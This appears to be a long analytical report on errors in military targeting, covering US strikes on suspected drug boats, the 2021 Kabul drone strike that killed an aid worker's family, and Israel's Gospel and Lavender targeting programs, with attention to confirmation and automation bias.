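Analysts can learn almost nothing about the people aboard a boat from its history if the crew changes from trip to trip. The Associated Press spoke to people who knew nine of the men killed in the strikes, all from the area around Güiria in the Venezuelan state of Sucre. Most were crewing a boat on a drug route for the first or second time, for at least $500 a trip. The men included labourers, a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver, two low-level career criminals and a well-known local crime boss.

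A boat may even be smuggling for someone other than the groups the administration says it is fighting. Jeremy McDermott of InSight Crime, which studies organised crime in the region, said that the networks in Sucre are local gangs and that they threw out Tren de Aragua, the Venezuelan gang on the administration's list, when it tried to move in.

The strikes have changed who goes to sea. The *New York Times* reported that whole communities in Colombia and Ecuador had given up fishing because traffickers and fishermen use similar-looking small boats. As in the Sami Ghar mountains, those who still go out are somewhat more likely to be the people the military wants, but they also include fishermen who cannot afford to stay at home.

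### What the Coast Guard found when it searched

Before the campaign, American law enforcement agencies generally detained suspected smugglers and brought them to trial (The Intercept, 2026). At sea this was mainly the Coast Guard's job. Its crews stop a boat, firing to warn or disable it if necessary, then board and search it. This lets them check the suspicion raised by the intelligence, and if it was wrong, the people on board are still alive.

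In late 2025 the Coast Guard wrote to Senator Rand Paul with its results for 1 September 2024 to 7 October 2025. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, quotes the letter to correct a widely shared post that reversed the figures and claimed that only 21 percent of the boats had drugs.

| Where the Coast Guard stopped suspected drug boats | Boats stopped | No contraband on board | No contraband and no apparent federal crime |
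|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 212 | 41 (19%) | 24 (11%) |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 (20%) | 11 (16%) |
| Off Venezuela (part of the Caribbean total) | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The Coast Guard did not use lethal force against any of the 212.

PolitiFact (2025) reports that 41 percent of the boats the US Coast Guard stopped in the 2021 fiscal year yielded no drugs. That share fell to 27 percent (34 of 125 boats) in 2024.

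If the 73 disclosed strikes hit one boat each, and 19 percent of the boats had no drugs, then roughly 14 boats were carrying none. The strikes have killed an average of 3.4 people each, so about 48 people would have died on those boats. The stricter figure of 11 percent, for boats with no sign of any federal crime, gives about 8 boats and 28 people. The 27 percent figure from 2024 gives about 20 boats.

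These percentages are shares of the suspected boats, so none of them is a false alarm rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many innocent boats passed without anyone suspecting them.

The military's error rate is probably lower. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told PolitiFact that people deciding whether to fire may demand much more certainty than people deciding whether to search. Some crews also throw their cargo overboard before the Coast Guard reaches them, so some boats found without drugs had been carrying them. A 2025 review of the Coast Guard's data for 2021 to 2023 found that some reports lacked seizure results or required documents.

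Other differences suggest the opposite. The Coast Guard had identified all 212 boats as suspected smugglers before it stopped them, and according to its performance report, its results depend on the quality and timeliness of the intelligence it receives. A boarding party also gets a much closer look than an aircraft does before anyone uses serious force. If a link three hops away is enough for a strike, the military's standard may not be very demanding.

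The figures for boats off Venezuela cover too few boats to support a conclusion, although they seem the most relevant. Finding 3 empty boats out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of empty boats anywhere from about 5 to 51 percent.

To expect fewer than one of 73 strikes to hit a boat without drugs, the military would need an error rate below 1.4 percent, about one-fourteenth of the Coast Guard's. Perhaps it has achieved this by striking only when it has evidence such as a recording of the crew discussing the cargo. If so, the files that Kaine read should contain that evidence.

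From September to November 2025, the military destroyed 22 boats, while the Coast Guard stopped 38, three more than it did in the same months of 2024. These figures come from a *New York Times* report quoted by Hill (2026), in *Even as U.S. Blows Up Boats, Coast Guard Captures Others at Sea*. The government now sends most of the captured crews home because the Justice Department has told prosecutors to mostly stop charging low-level offenders. Crews facing a ten-year minimum sentence used to trade information for a shorter one. People involved in the process warned the newspaper that losing this information could damage intelligence on smuggling routes, which presumably helps the military choose boats to attack.

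### The first boat

The boat that the military attacked on 2 September 2025 was 40 feet long and had four 200-horsepower engines. It had left Venezuela's Paria Peninsula during the night. According to *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026), officers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina watched it on live video and could see the men clearly. A military aircraft that looked civilian flew low enough for the people on the boat to notice, and they turned back towards Venezuela.

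This boat carried 11 people, an unusually large number. Almost all the later strikes killed between one and four people, and no other strike killed ten or more on a single boat. A government source who attended a classified briefing told Turse that carrying 11 people on a drug run would be a high risk for a cartel. At a briefing in Congress, members asked Rear Admiral Brian Bennett, who oversaw special operations for the Joint Staff, whether any of the people could have been victims of human trafficking. "They could be," he replied, according to two people who were there.

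Bennett acknowledged only that trafficking victims might have been on the boat, and no one has shown that they were. One of the dead was Luis "Che" Martínez, whom the Associated Press described as a longtime local crime boss. His presence makes smuggling more likely, but the other ten could have been crew, paying passengers or people he was trafficking.

If the strike did kill trafficking victims, the officers misinterpreted why the 11 people they could see were on the boat, and better cameras would not have prevented that mistake. The boat's turning back is also weak evidence of why they were there, since anyone might turn back when a strange plane dives at them.

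Two men survived the first missile and climbed onto the overturned hull. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) reports that they drifted for about 45 minutes before Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, consulted his legal adviser and had them killed with another missile. *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the White House called this self-defence, intended to make sure the boat was destroyed.

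### A farm and a fishing boat in Ecuador

In March 2026 the United States said it had helped to bomb a traffickers' camp in northern Ecuador. The *New York Times* reported later that month that the site was a dairy farm. Isacson and Walsh, who summarise the newspaper's findings, add that American and Ecuadorian forces planned the raid together and that it led to no arrests. Ecuadorian soldiers allegedly tortured some of the people at the farm. A working farm could also shelter traffickers, but a strike on land is much easier to check than one at sea, because reporters can identify the place afterwards, whereas a boat and its cargo usually sink.

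The case of an Ecuadorian fishing boat, *La Negra Francisca Duarte II*, is much less certain. Its crew say that two small drones carrying explosives attacked it near the Galápagos Islands on 17 March 2026. In *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike*, Rios quotes the crew's lawyer as saying that the Ecuadorian navy had boarded the boat hours earlier and cleared the crew. The crew all survived and sued the United States for damages in November.

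The Pentagon has denied involvement and has not announced this strike. IBTimes UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* reports that Human Rights Watch found satellite evidence of a fire near the boat's last known position but could not establish who launched the drones. The case is therefore not a proven American mistake. If the crew are right, though, somebody attacked the boat after a search had already shown what it was carrying.

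### Where the cocaine went

Trump says the strikes are necessary because stopping boats at sea has been "totally ineffective" for 30 years. He said this at about the time the Coast Guard announced that it had seized a record 225 metric tons of cocaine in a year (Fortune, 2025). The record may reflect better policing, but traffickers may also have been shipping more.

In January 2026 Trump claimed that the strikes had cut the drugs entering the country by sea by 97 percent. Two months later Joseph Humire, a Pentagon official, told Congress that movements of drug vessels in the Caribbean had fallen by 20 percent, according to The Intercept. Southern Command has told the inspector general that it cannot publicly release the measures it uses to judge the campaign.

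Even an accurate count of boats would not show how much cocaine gets through, because traffickers can change routes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a load is worth $1 million on delivery. Crossing open water costs $50,000 and nine boats in ten arrive, so the owner can expect to make $850,000 a load. Short trips along the coast are just as safe but cost $100,000, which leaves $800,000, so he uses the open water. When air strikes reduce the success rate there to eight in ten, he can expect only $750,000 and switches to the coast. Open-water traffic has then fallen by 100 percent, but nine loads in ten still arrive, and the owner's expected profit has fallen by only $50,000 a load.

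The effect of the strikes depends on what other routes are available and whether crews refuse to sail or demand more money. Crews who will sail for $500 are cheap to replace, but fear could make replacements more expensive. If traffickers' costs rose enough, cocaine in the United States should eventually become more expensive or less pure.

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2026 on reviews by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the Pentagon, which MarineLink's *Recent Changes in U.S. At-Sea Interdiction of Illicit Narcotics* summarises. The DEA's analysts reportedly found no effect of the strikes on the supply or price of cocaine in the United States, and the Pentagon found no effect on its purity. The DEA's analysts also found that traffickers had switched to routes through other countries' waters and to other transport, such as aircraft. The traffickers seem to have avoided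 the attacks, as the North Vietnamese drivers avoided the sensors.

The effect on fentanyl is likely to be smaller still, because most of it enters by land from Mexico. According to the report that Hill quotes, the Coast Guard has seized fentanyl in these waters in only three years since 2003, about 50 pounds in total.

### The legal dispute and the inspector general's review

The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. In a classified opinion, the Justice Department argues that the drugs on the boats are lawful military targets because selling them pays for the cartels' side of that conflict. The cargo is therefore central to the legal case, but a boat's route cannot establish what it is carrying. An official who has read the opinion told Turse that the military had killed people the opinion did not cover. Southern Command denies this and says every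 target meets the Justice Department's criteria.

Critics such as Isacson and Walsh reject the argument because they say there is no war, so the laws of war do not apply and the strikes are murder. Ben Saul, the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, wrote in September 2026 that the strikes "plausibly constitute crimes against humanity". On this view, the accuracy of the intelligence hardly matters, because a government may not kill even a proven smuggler who poses no immediate threat.

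According to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), the Pentagon has reported that the boat strikes killed no civilians. The administration treats everyone on the boats as a "narco-terrorist" or an affiliate of one, so this figure may reflect how it classifies the dead more than what anyone has learned about them. Signature strikes have the same problem.

On 11 May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of whether the military had followed the six-phase joint targeting cycle in choosing boats. Military Times' *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US military’s strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026) reports that the office started the evaluation on its own initiative and has given no date for finishing it. In late October the Associated Press still described the evaluation as planned.

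The evaluation will not consider whether the strikes are legal. It could still be useful if it examines how staff developed each target and whether they asked the intelligence agencies to vet it. American doctrine makes this vetting optional.

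## The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone destroyed a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation based in California. Analysts had watched him for about eight hours and concluded that he was preparing to bomb the airport. According to public accounts, people rather than software chose the car and interpreted the driver's actions, so the case is a useful baseline for judging automated systems.

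### A car and a compound

On 26 August, while American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans there. General Frank McKenzie, the head of American forces in the region, described what followed at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the drone strike, the strike cell (the team in Qatar that directed the attack) and commanders at the airport received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of them conflicting. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. Intelligence also indicated that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound. As many as six Reaper drones watched it on the morning of the 29th, and at 8:52 a white Corolla arrived there.

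The analysts could learn very little from the make of the car. Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan and often feature in threat reports, according to *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a Just Security article by a former government official. McKenzie said the cell selected this one because of its movement at the compound, so the case against the car depended on the cell having identified the right compound.

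McKenzie was still sure of the compound in September, because militants had fired rockets from it or close by the day after the strike. But Just Security cites later *New York Times* reporting that suggests the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, investigated the strike that autumn. He said the failure was probably in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house" rather than in the intelligence itself, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The analysts may therefore have attached a genuine warning to the wrong house and car. Said told reporters that American forces never tracked the Corolla that the intelligence was about, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

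### Ahmadi's day

The table compares McKenzie's timeline with what reporters later established. The explanations come mainly from Just Security and from *New York Times* reporting described in Schmitt and Mazzetti (2021) and in The Times of Israel's *US drone strike mistakenly targeted Afghan aid worker carrying water*.

| Time | What the analysts saw | How they read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
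| 8:52 | The car stops at the suspected compound, where a man hands over a bag | A visit to an ISIS-K hideout; the airport bomber had used a computer bag | Ahmadi picking up a computer on the way to work |
| 9:05 | A third man gets in, carrying a bag | McKenzie did not say | A passenger going to the same office |
| 9:35–11:22 | The men enter a building, and later unload bags and jugs from the car | At about the time they unloaded, a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | A morning at the aid organisation's office |
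| 12:11–1:27 | At least two men get out at another office building, then return to the car | McKenzie did not say | McKenzie did not say |
| 2:00–3:47 | Back at the aid office, men load the boot | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's family |
| 3:47–4:39 | The car drops off three men at different places | McKenzie did not say | Passengers getting out on Ahmadi's way home |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a man walks up to it | A possible car bomb within reach of the airport, and a fellow conspirator | Ahmadi's home, and his cousin Naser |

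By an unlucky coincidence, the report about the cell leader arrived just as men were unloading a car that the analysts already suspected. People drop off supplies all the time in a city of millions. Ahmadi filled water containers at work because Kabul was short of water after the government collapsed and the supply at his house was erratic.

The strength of such clues depends on how much more often a bomber would produce them than an innocent driver would. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a white Corolla at the compound is the bomber's. The analysts then see a bag change hands, men loading heavy containers, and the car stopping near the airport. If each of these is ten times as likely when the driver is a bomber, and they are independent, the chance rises to 91 percent. If each is only twice as likely, because many people in Kabul carry laptops and fetch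 water, the chance rises to about 7 percent. Confirmation bias pushes people towards the higher figure, because once they expect a bomber, they stop asking how often other people do the same things.

McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, and also that there was no time to develop a pattern of life. These statements can both be true, because the analysts followed the car for eight hours, which is a long time, but only on one day, so they had no record of its normal movements for comparison. If they had followed it for several weeks, they would probably have seen the same man drive to the same office each working day. The trip would then have looked like a commute, although that would not have proved him innocent.

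### Two minutes in the courtyard

The commander of the strike cell had the authority to fire. By 4:51 the car was closer to the airport than it had been all day, and McKenzie said the cell struck then because the car was stationary, which was supposed to reduce the danger to civilians. That reasoning would make sense on a busy road, but this car was stationary because its driver had come home to his family. The cell chose a single Hellfire missile, set to explode inside the car, and fired at 4:53.

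The cell had reported two men, one in the car and one beside it. The man beside it was Naser, a former contractor for the American military. The analysts suspected Ahmadi because he had visited the compound, and they suspected Naser because he approached Ahmadi. As with the "three hops" in the boat strikes, one doubtful link cast suspicion on people further along the chain.

The strike cell did not notice the children. Said's review found one child in the video from two minutes before the launch, and he told the *New York Times* that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before it. He said the child was "100 percent not obvious" to someone watching live, which is believable because the analysts were concentrating on a car. Just Security asks why, after twenty years of complaints that drone strikes killed children, the cell had nobody assigned to look for them.

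CNN and the *New York Times* also reported that CIA analysts had seen signs of children before the strike, but that the warning did not reach the operators in time. The CIA analysts were not in the same place as the strike cell. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reports that even the support teams operating the drones and other platforms could add context only by typing into a secure chat.

The Center for Civilians in Conflict lists the dead as Ahmadi; his children Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10; his cousin Naser, 30; and Arwin, Benyamin, Hayat, Malika and Somaya, aged between two and seven.

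### From "righteous strike" to apology

The explosion seemed to confirm that the analysts were right. On 30 August Major General Hank Taylor of the Joint Staff told reporters that large secondary explosions showed the car had held a substantial amount of explosive material, according to a CNN transcript (2021). Two days later General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack "a righteous strike".

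The first explanations also got the sequence of events wrong. An American official told ABC News that commanders had ordered the strike after two men loaded apparent explosives into the car in the courtyard, Good Morning America reported. According to McKenzie's timeline, the loading took place at the aid office and had ended more than an hour earlier, and the car was in the courtyard for only two minutes.

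Unlike the strike cell, reporters from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had people in Kabul who could visit the house and talk to the family and Ahmadi's colleagues. The *Times* also obtained security camera footage of his day. Explosives experts told the newspapers that the missile had caused the only significant explosion, since the buildings around the courtyard were still standing and nearby trees had kept some of their leaves. Central Command later decided that the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car, although it could not rule out a small amount of explosive. Burning fuel had similarly misled gunship crews over the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

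On 17 September McKenzie admitted that the strike was a mistake, apologised, and said that Ahmadi was unlikely to have had any connection with ISIS-K.

According to The Dallas Express's account of investigation documents that became public in 2023, analysts began to hear reports and see footage of civilian casualties within minutes of the strike. A few hours later they reviewed the video frame by frame and concluded that at least three children had died, and an officer told the two top American commanders in Afghanistan. Central Command's statement later that day still called the reports of civilian casualties unclear. McKenzie has pointed out that this statement, issued about six hours after the strike, did acknowledge the possibility. Milley publicly defended the strike three days after it took place.

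### The proposal for a dissenting reviewer

Said investigated for 45 days and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He blamed a combination of execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information between the strike cell and its supporting teams, and a review of how the military checks for civilians before a strike.

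He proposed countering confirmation bias with a "red team", someone whose job during the operation is to argue against the prevailing interpretation. In Kabul this person might have asked how many other white Corollas had passed the compound that morning, who worked in the building where the car spent so long, and what else people carry in jugs. None of these questions required secret intelligence to answer, and the answer to the second could have changed the outcome.

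The proposal is limited because a reviewer who reads the same warnings before watching the same video will probably see a bomber too. It might work better to show the video to somebody who has not heard about the white Corolla and ask what the driver seems to be doing. The reviewer also needs to be able to look up facts and have the power to delay the strike, since an objection posted in a crowded chat may go unread.

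Said meant his recommendations only for urgent defensive strikes in cities, not for the usual counter-terrorism strikes that follow days of surveillance. An article in Just Security argues that this scope is too narrow. More time would help prevent some errors, but an analyst can also spend several days collecting observations of innocent behaviour that seem to support a mistaken assumption.

### Was it lawful?

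Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said found no violation of the law of war and no individual conduct that amounted to criminal negligence. He described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. The Pentagon later decided not to punish anyone.

An honest mistake can be lawful if the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. Defenders of the decision can point to the bombing three days earlier, the stream of warnings, and the lack of American forces outside the airport who could go and look. Vergun, in *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*, reports that Said also noted he had weeks to review data that the strike cell had to judge in hours. The rules for this kind of strike reportedly required only "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians, not the "near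 certainty" required for many other strikes.

The aid office is the main reason to doubt the official conclusion. The car spent more than three and a half hours there over two visits, nearly half the time that the analysts watched it, yet they apparently never learned whose office it was. They could probably have found out, because it belonged to an American organisation in a city where American forces had spent twenty years. The military also had reason to expect this kind of failure. In 2015, an American aircrew without proper use of a no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack, destroyed a hospital in Afghanistan and killed more than forty people.

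If nobody had given the strike cell a usable list of aid offices, its individual members may not have been negligent, but the armed forces as a whole could still have failed to take a feasible precaution. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International USA made a similar objection in the organisation's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), complaining of long-standing problems in how the military analyses intelligence.

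Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Said's report is classified and, he said, so is some of the evidence for his account. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind such strikes "often razor thin", but its reporters had not seen the secret intelligence in this case. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee and had been briefed on the strike, said he had serious concerns that the public summary did not address. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) separately examined whether the strike had followed the department's procedures, but it is also classified.

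### What software might have changed

A program could have checked each stop against a list of aid offices, schools and clinics. If the list had contained the right entry, the program would have alerted the cell at 9:35, more than seven hours before the strike. Such a check requires a complete and current list but no artificial intelligence. An out-of-date entry can also cause harm, an issue that arose again with the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The alert would not have cleared Ahmadi, since a bomber could work for a charity, but it would have given the analysts an innocent explanation for most of his day.

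Software could also have counted the white Corollas the drones flew over, to show how little the description narrowed the search. Computer vision might have detected the child two minutes before the launch, because it can examine the whole courtyard in every frame while people watch the car. But the people in the courtyard appeared small and were partly hidden, so it could easily have missed them.

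No program could have shown what was inside the containers, and one trained on earlier bomb plots might well have labelled them as explosives too. Software that ranks cars by their links to suspected places would have flagged Ahmadi's car at 8:52. It would then have raised his score for the bag, the jugs and the man in the courtyard, for the same reasons that the analysts grew more suspicious. A high score might have reassured the analysts through automation bias, which later experiments have tested. A commander who saw only the score would not have known how much of it depended on one guess about a house.

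## Israel's Gospel system and the production of building targets

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is an Israeli program that recommends places to attack. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence branch, developed it, and the army first used it in combat in May 2021, during an 11-day war in Gaza. It became widely known in the much larger war that followed Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. The army was soon striking hundreds of targets a day in that war, whereas the strike cell in Kabul had spent eight hours on one car.

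The army has published a description of the program, and a few former officials have discussed it openly. Most of what is known about how analysts used it comes from unnamed soldiers and officers who spoke to journalists. They had reason to stay anonymous, since describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that outsiders can rarely tell what part such a system played in a particular attack, and none of the accounts used here links a specific destroyed building to a Gospel recommendation.

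### From sensor data to a suggested building

According to the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), the Gospel combines large amounts of data from separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to examine more closely because they are more likely than others to be linked to an armed group. The IDF lists the kinds of intelligence its analysts generally use, such as aerial images, intercepted calls, informants and captured documents, but does not specify which of these the Gospel receives.

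The Washington Post reported in December 2024, mostly from unnamed people who knew the systems, that the data included signals from drones, F-35 aircraft and underground seismic monitors, as well as intercepted messages. The army matched these with databases of phone numbers, social media profiles and known contacts. Hundreds of smaller algorithms made predictions from the data, and the Gospel collected their results for analysts to search.

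One of these algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. This saves a lot of time in observation, the first of the six steps. Interpretation still needs other evidence, because farmers also dig and cover the ground.

It is less clear whether the Gospel produces complete targets. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) quotes Tal Mimran, who worked on targeting for the Israeli government in earlier operations, as saying that it "imitates what a group of intelligence officers used to do". In *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, its analyst Noah Sylvia argued that to produce a complete target, a program would have to judge the reliability of every source, combine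 the sources and perhaps estimate civilian deaths. He thought it more likely that the software pointed out areas of interest and people did the rest. The army's description is close to his. However, *A mass assassination factory*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call in November 2023, cites unnamed intelligence sources who said that the Gospel automatically recommended attacks on the homes of suspected militants.

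The version used in 2021 had a flaw in its training data. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, found that the program was trained on plenty of examples of targets but none of places that analysts had examined and rejected, because the army had not kept those examples.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of past targets had visitors late at night. A program trained only on those targets will treat late visitors as a strong clue. If 70 percent of rejected buildings also had late visitors, because they were bakeries, clinics or crowded family homes, the clue barely helps tell the two groups apart. The program cannot learn this without the files on rejected buildings. Blaise Misztal of the institute told Brumfiel in 2023 that he hoped the army had since fixed the problem.

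### From a list of people to a list of homes

Three unnamed people told The Washington Post that Lavender, another Israeli program, scored Palestinians on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise a person's score. In wartime, many people who have nothing to do with an armed group move house and lose their phones.

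The army has replied that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, in a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It also says that an entry in the database is not enough to make someone a target. But at a Tel Aviv University conference, Colonel Yoav, a Unit 8200 commander, described how his unit ranked people. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said the unit took an original group, worked out its members' close personal connections, calculated relevant features and ranked the results. Both statements could be true if one program calculates the scores and Lavender stores them.

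A list of suspected militants can be used to select buildings once it is matched with their home addresses. Lavender's estimates reportedly fed into the Gospel, and a tool called "Where's Daddy?" helped the army strike suspected militants in their family homes. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes an unnamed intelligence officer explaining the preference for homes: "It's much easier to bomb a family's home". +972 Magazine's sources said that in most cases there was no military activity in these homes, so the building was a target only because of who lived there.

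The army can be wrong about whether a person is a militant, where he lives and whether he is at home. Ynet reports that, according to unnamed sources, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found it 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for the 37,000 people in the IBTimes headline, 3,700 of them would have been wrongly identified. Suppose, using invented figures, that the army has the right address for 90 percent of the people on the list, and that 80 percent of them are at home when the bomb lands. The chance that a strike reaches the intended person and that he is a militant would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 percent.

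The last of these links failed in a strike on 10 October 2023 that killed 40 people in an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on one of the upper floors but was out at the time. It is not known whether either program played a part in the strike.

### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

The best-known claim about the new methods comes from Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli armed forces until January 2023. He said in Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the 2021 war "this machine" produced 100 a day, half of which were attacked. By "machine" he meant the Targeting Directorate, a unit of hundreds of soldiers that uses artificial intelligence, so software accounted for only part of the increase.

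An increase from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is 730-fold. Other estimates are much lower. According to Daily Alert, Kochavi said while still in office that the army could now identify a year's worth of targets in a month or two, which is 6 to 12 times as fast. Mimran's estimate falls in between. He said that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related programs could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is at least 50 times as fast.

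The figures for the 2021 war do not agree either. At 100 targets a day, the directorate would have produced about 1,100 in 11 days. But Colonel Yoav said that digital methods had helped produce 200 new targets. The Washington Post, apparently describing the same talk, reported that the army had used data science to hit 450.

When Kochavi gave the old figure of 50 a year, he was presumably counting only certain targets, such as new sites that analysts had researched in depth, and leaving out rocket launchers and other targets that appeared during the fighting. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken a century to find at that rate.

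+972 Magazine collected the totals for each war, from which the daily averages follow.

| War in Gaza | Length in days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

By mid-December 2023 the total had passed 22,000. Nobody outside the army knows how many of these targets came from the Gospel. On 2 November the army announced that it had attacked more than 12,000 targets, according to dpa's *Israel says it has hit more than 12,000 targets in Gaza*. The Washington Post later reported that the Gospel had helped the army bomb all 12,000, and a +972 reporter told Democracy Now! (2023) that the targets division had created that many. But The Times of Israel's *IDF says it's using AI* credits the army's targets centre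 with only about 1,200 new targets. That figure may cover just the first days of the ground offensive, so the centre may have supplied more than a tenth of the 12,000.

### What the totals leave out

A target enters these totals when the army attacks it, whether or not the intelligence was right, so the totals measure only how much the army attacked. If the Israeli army had carried out the Kabul strike, it would have counted Ahmadi's Corolla as one target struck. Task Force Alpha's truck counts were at least presented as a measure of damage to the enemy, even if they were a poor one.

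Striking more targets can also increase the number of mistakes, even if the error rate falls. Suppose an army strikes 100 places a day and 10 percent are wrong. If new software halves the error rate to 5 percent and lets the army strike 400 places a day, the number of wrong strikes doubles from 10 a day to 20.

Measuring success by the number of targets produced may also raise the error rate, because an analyst who rejects a doubtful building adds nothing to the count. An unnamed source who had worked in the targets division told +972 Magazine that its staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

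To measure accuracy, the army would need to randomly sample the places it struck and find out what had been there. It could have done this for some of them in Gaza, because its ground troops later entered many of the areas it had bombed. Sampling the places that analysts rejected would also help show how often they overrule the program and whether they are right to do so.

### How long the analysts looked

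Under IDF procedures, an analyst examines the Gospel's suggestion and the sources behind it, then decides whether the object is a military objective. The rules forbid analysts to rely on the suggestion alone. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

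People who spoke to The Washington Post said that before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. The newspaper reports that in the early days of the war about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in what it calls the target factory. Many analysts had to vet recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender, and the vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person would look at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

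The number of strikes alone does not prove that the checks were brief. If 300 people each worked eight hours a day, they could have spent an average of more than five person-hours on each of the roughly 430 targets struck daily. But if only a third of them vetted targets, and they looked at three candidates for every one attacked, the average would have been less than 40 minutes per candidate.

Three minutes may be enough to confirm that a rocket launcher in a photograph is at the stated coordinates, but not to read a family's intercepted messages and work out whether one of its members still belongs to Hamas.

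The most serious allegations concern people on Lavender's lists. Two people told The Washington Post that at the start of the war the army reduced the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division had attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male. These accounts also matter for buildings because the army often attacked the people on the lists at home.

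The army denies that its tools replace analysts and says that each analyst examines the Gospel's suggestions independently. Its statement mostly describes its rules, while the unnamed soldiers describe what some people did. Both accounts could be accurate if soldiers ignored the rules or commanders relaxed them under pressure.

Sylvia reports that the army aims for a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's. But an analyst who has already seen the Gospel's recommendation could match it because of automation bias. Mimran said analysts under pressure may be tempted to "flow with the machine".

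A former senior military official told The Washington Post that reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. Analysts could open the data behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not know when to ask for it. This mattered because the software made mistakes that a fluent Arabic speaker might have caught. Three people said Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists. An internal audit found that some of the language programs processed important slang incorrectly, and another found one of them less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from references to the fruit.

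### Did it make the strikes more precise?

The army told The Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate. This is plausible for some tasks. A program that finds a buried launcher in a field may let the army hit the launcher instead of shelling the whole area. But the army has not published error rates to support the general claim.

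According to United Nations figures in +972 Magazine, 20 families in Gaza lost ten or more members in the 2014 war, and at least 312 did in the first five weeks of the 2023 war. Some of the increase is due to the larger number of strikes, but these losses were also about six times as frequent per target. There was one such family for every 48 targets struck in 2023, compared with one for roughly every 260 to 310 in 2014.

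The army had changed its rules on harming civilians, which probably mattered more than the software. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said the air force no longer fired small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". Mimran said that in 2014 the army had accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, said that in the later war it accepted about 15 for a low-level militant. The army says its assessments follow the law of war.

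Sylvia argued that most of the civilian harm from air strikes was "intentional and accounted for", because people approved every strike with a good idea of what would happen. If he is right, a strike could have killed a family even if the Gospel's information about who lived in the building was correct.

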